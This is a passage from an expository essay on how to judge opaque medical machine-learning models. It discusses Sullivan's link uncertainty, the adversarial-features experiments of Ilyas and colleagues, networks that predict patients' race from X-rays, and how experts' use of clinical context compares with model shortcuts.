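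Sullivan's first example is a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board eventually became segregated, although no coin required more than 30% of its neighbours to be like itself. The model shows only how a town could become segregated. To say that real towns did so for this reason, researchers need evidence about why people move. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

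She then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque. One classifies skin lesions from photographs, and she judges its link uncertainty to be low because a great deal of research links a mole's appearance to melanoma. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which its developers suspected was because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups, so having had the test was not very informative about a patient. This suggests that the network partly followed doctors' decisions to order tests, much as a drain reflects a doctor's decision to treat. The third network guessed people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, with an AUC of 0.91 for men. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile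 pictures. Sullivan says the link uncertainty in this case is vast.

In the skin example, research linking a mole's appearance to cancer supports the use of appearance in general, but not the particular features that one network has learned. In the audit of skin classifiers described earlier, dermatologists rejected some of the features the classifiers used. Sullivan's later work makes the more precise claim that what matters is which higher-level features a model relies on. A hospital still has to find out which features its model uses.

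Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares machine-learning models to highly simplified toy models, which can succeed without resembling what they describe. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without deriving it from a theory. Neither comparison requires a model to work as an expert does. But in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that a greater risk from being wrong calls for stronger outside validation and more transparency. For a dangerous disease, then, her position is somewhat closer to the view that a model must share the experts' reasons.

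The stable-link view distinguishes learning something true about a disease from learning what experts know about it. The knee network may have done only the first. The view is hard to apply, because nobody can check whether a feature stays valid without some idea of what the feature is. The usual substitute is to test the model in many places, which brings back the problem of choosing those places.

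### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Some features may be impossible for any expert to recognise. Someone with access to an image network can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, but the network will call it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these tiny changes alter patterns that really do distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Many researchers had previously seen the errors as a quirk of the networks.

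"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature *f* as useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, where *y* is +1 or −1 for the two classes. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the small change to each image that lowers *y* × *f*(*x*) most. Suppose cats are +1 and dogs are −1, and a faint pattern has the value 0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs. The average is 0.1, so the pattern is useful. If an invisible change can shift its value by 0.3, the worst-case average is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the pattern isn't robustly useful.

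The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers changed each training photograph invisibly until a network put it in a chosen wrong category, then relabelled it with that category. A photograph that looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

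| Wrong category for each training photograph | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Always the next category in a fixed order | 43.7% |
| None (ordinary training) | 95.3% |

Guessing would give 10%. The middle row is the most informative because every visible feature in that version pointed to the wrong category. A network that had learned to go by shapes or fur would have got the test photographs wrong, so this one could reach 43.7% only through patterns that people had not seen in the images.

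The result supports the stable-link view over the assumption that a feature people can't see must be meaningless. It doesn't show that such features are safe to use, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. If a deliberate change too small to see can reverse a pattern, a different scanner or file compression might also disturb it. The line at the edge of the lung can be faint too, but a radiologist can at least notice when the image is too blurred to show it.

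### Reading race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found a signal in medical images that no expert uses. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, where AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans and mammograms, though less accurately.

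The researchers tried to find out how the networks recognised race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. The networks still worked when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows, and usually when given only one ninth of the image. Networks trained on heavily filtered X-rays still recognised race even when the researchers could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. However, a network trained on data with an equal mix of diseases scored 0.75, so disease may have contributed more than the other controls suggest, although a smaller training set could also explain the lower score.

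Gichoya and colleagues say radiologists widely believe they can't identify race from such images, but report no test of this belief. The result also varies by type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate, did not carry over well and seemed to depend on confounders. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity even from vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure.

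The X-ray networks meet the reliability view's standard, since they work at new hospitals. They also meet the stable-link view's standard, as long as the task is to predict race. A problem arises when a diagnostic model can use the same signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital has recorded a disease in 20% of one group of patients and 10% of another, and that the signs on a certain X-ray are six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with those signs has a 60% probability of disease if they belong to the first group and 40% if they belong to the second. With a cut-off of 50%, a model that had learned both rates would flag the first patient but not the second, although their X-rays show the same signs.

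If the recorded rates are correct, this is how a statistician would reason. If the second group's rate is low because doctors have more often missed the disease in those patients, the model will keep missing it, and its agreement with the expert labels will look excellent because the labels miss the same cases. Nobody could tell from the X-rays which was happening. This is a strong case for the reasons view, or at least for reporting results by group.

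Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different outcomes, but their experiments don't establish this. The experiments show that networks can be trained to predict race, and other studies show that diagnostic models perform unequally. The team didn't test whether changing the racial signal changes a diagnosis.

### When experts use context

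Experts also use information from outside the image, such as symptoms, blood tests and earlier scans. If it is legitimate for them to use this context, calling it a shortcut when a model uses it requires some argument.

Suppose that of every 100 patients with a chest drain, 70 had a pneumothorax and 30 had fluid around the lung. A model that has learned this association raises its pneumothorax score for all 100. A radiologist also notices the drain, but stops treating it as a hint of pneumothorax after reading on the request form that it was put in to remove fluid. The model cannot make this exception, which depends on knowing why a drain usually suggests pneumothorax.

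Whether context helps also depends on who receives the answer. A radiologist may be right to report pneumonia more readily in a patient with a fever if the report is the final diagnosis. The same judgement would be misleading as a second opinion, because the treating doctor may then count the fever twice, as with the recent fall in the hip fracture example.

Experts also take shortcuts in the ordinary sense, as clinicians do when they rely on the size of the optic disc and essay raters may do when they rely on length. A model that learned these habits would share the experts' reasons, including the bad ones. Anyone who requires a model to share the experts' reasons must therefore say which reasons are acceptable, and can settle that only by checking them against something other than the experts, such as a biopsy or the patient's later health.

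Researchers can test people in the same way as models. For example, they could give radiologists the same X-rays with the patient's correct history, with no history, and with another patient's history. If the radiologists are more accurate with the correct history, it is adding evidence. If a wrong history changes their readings just as much, even when the image plainly contradicts it, they are relying on the history too much.
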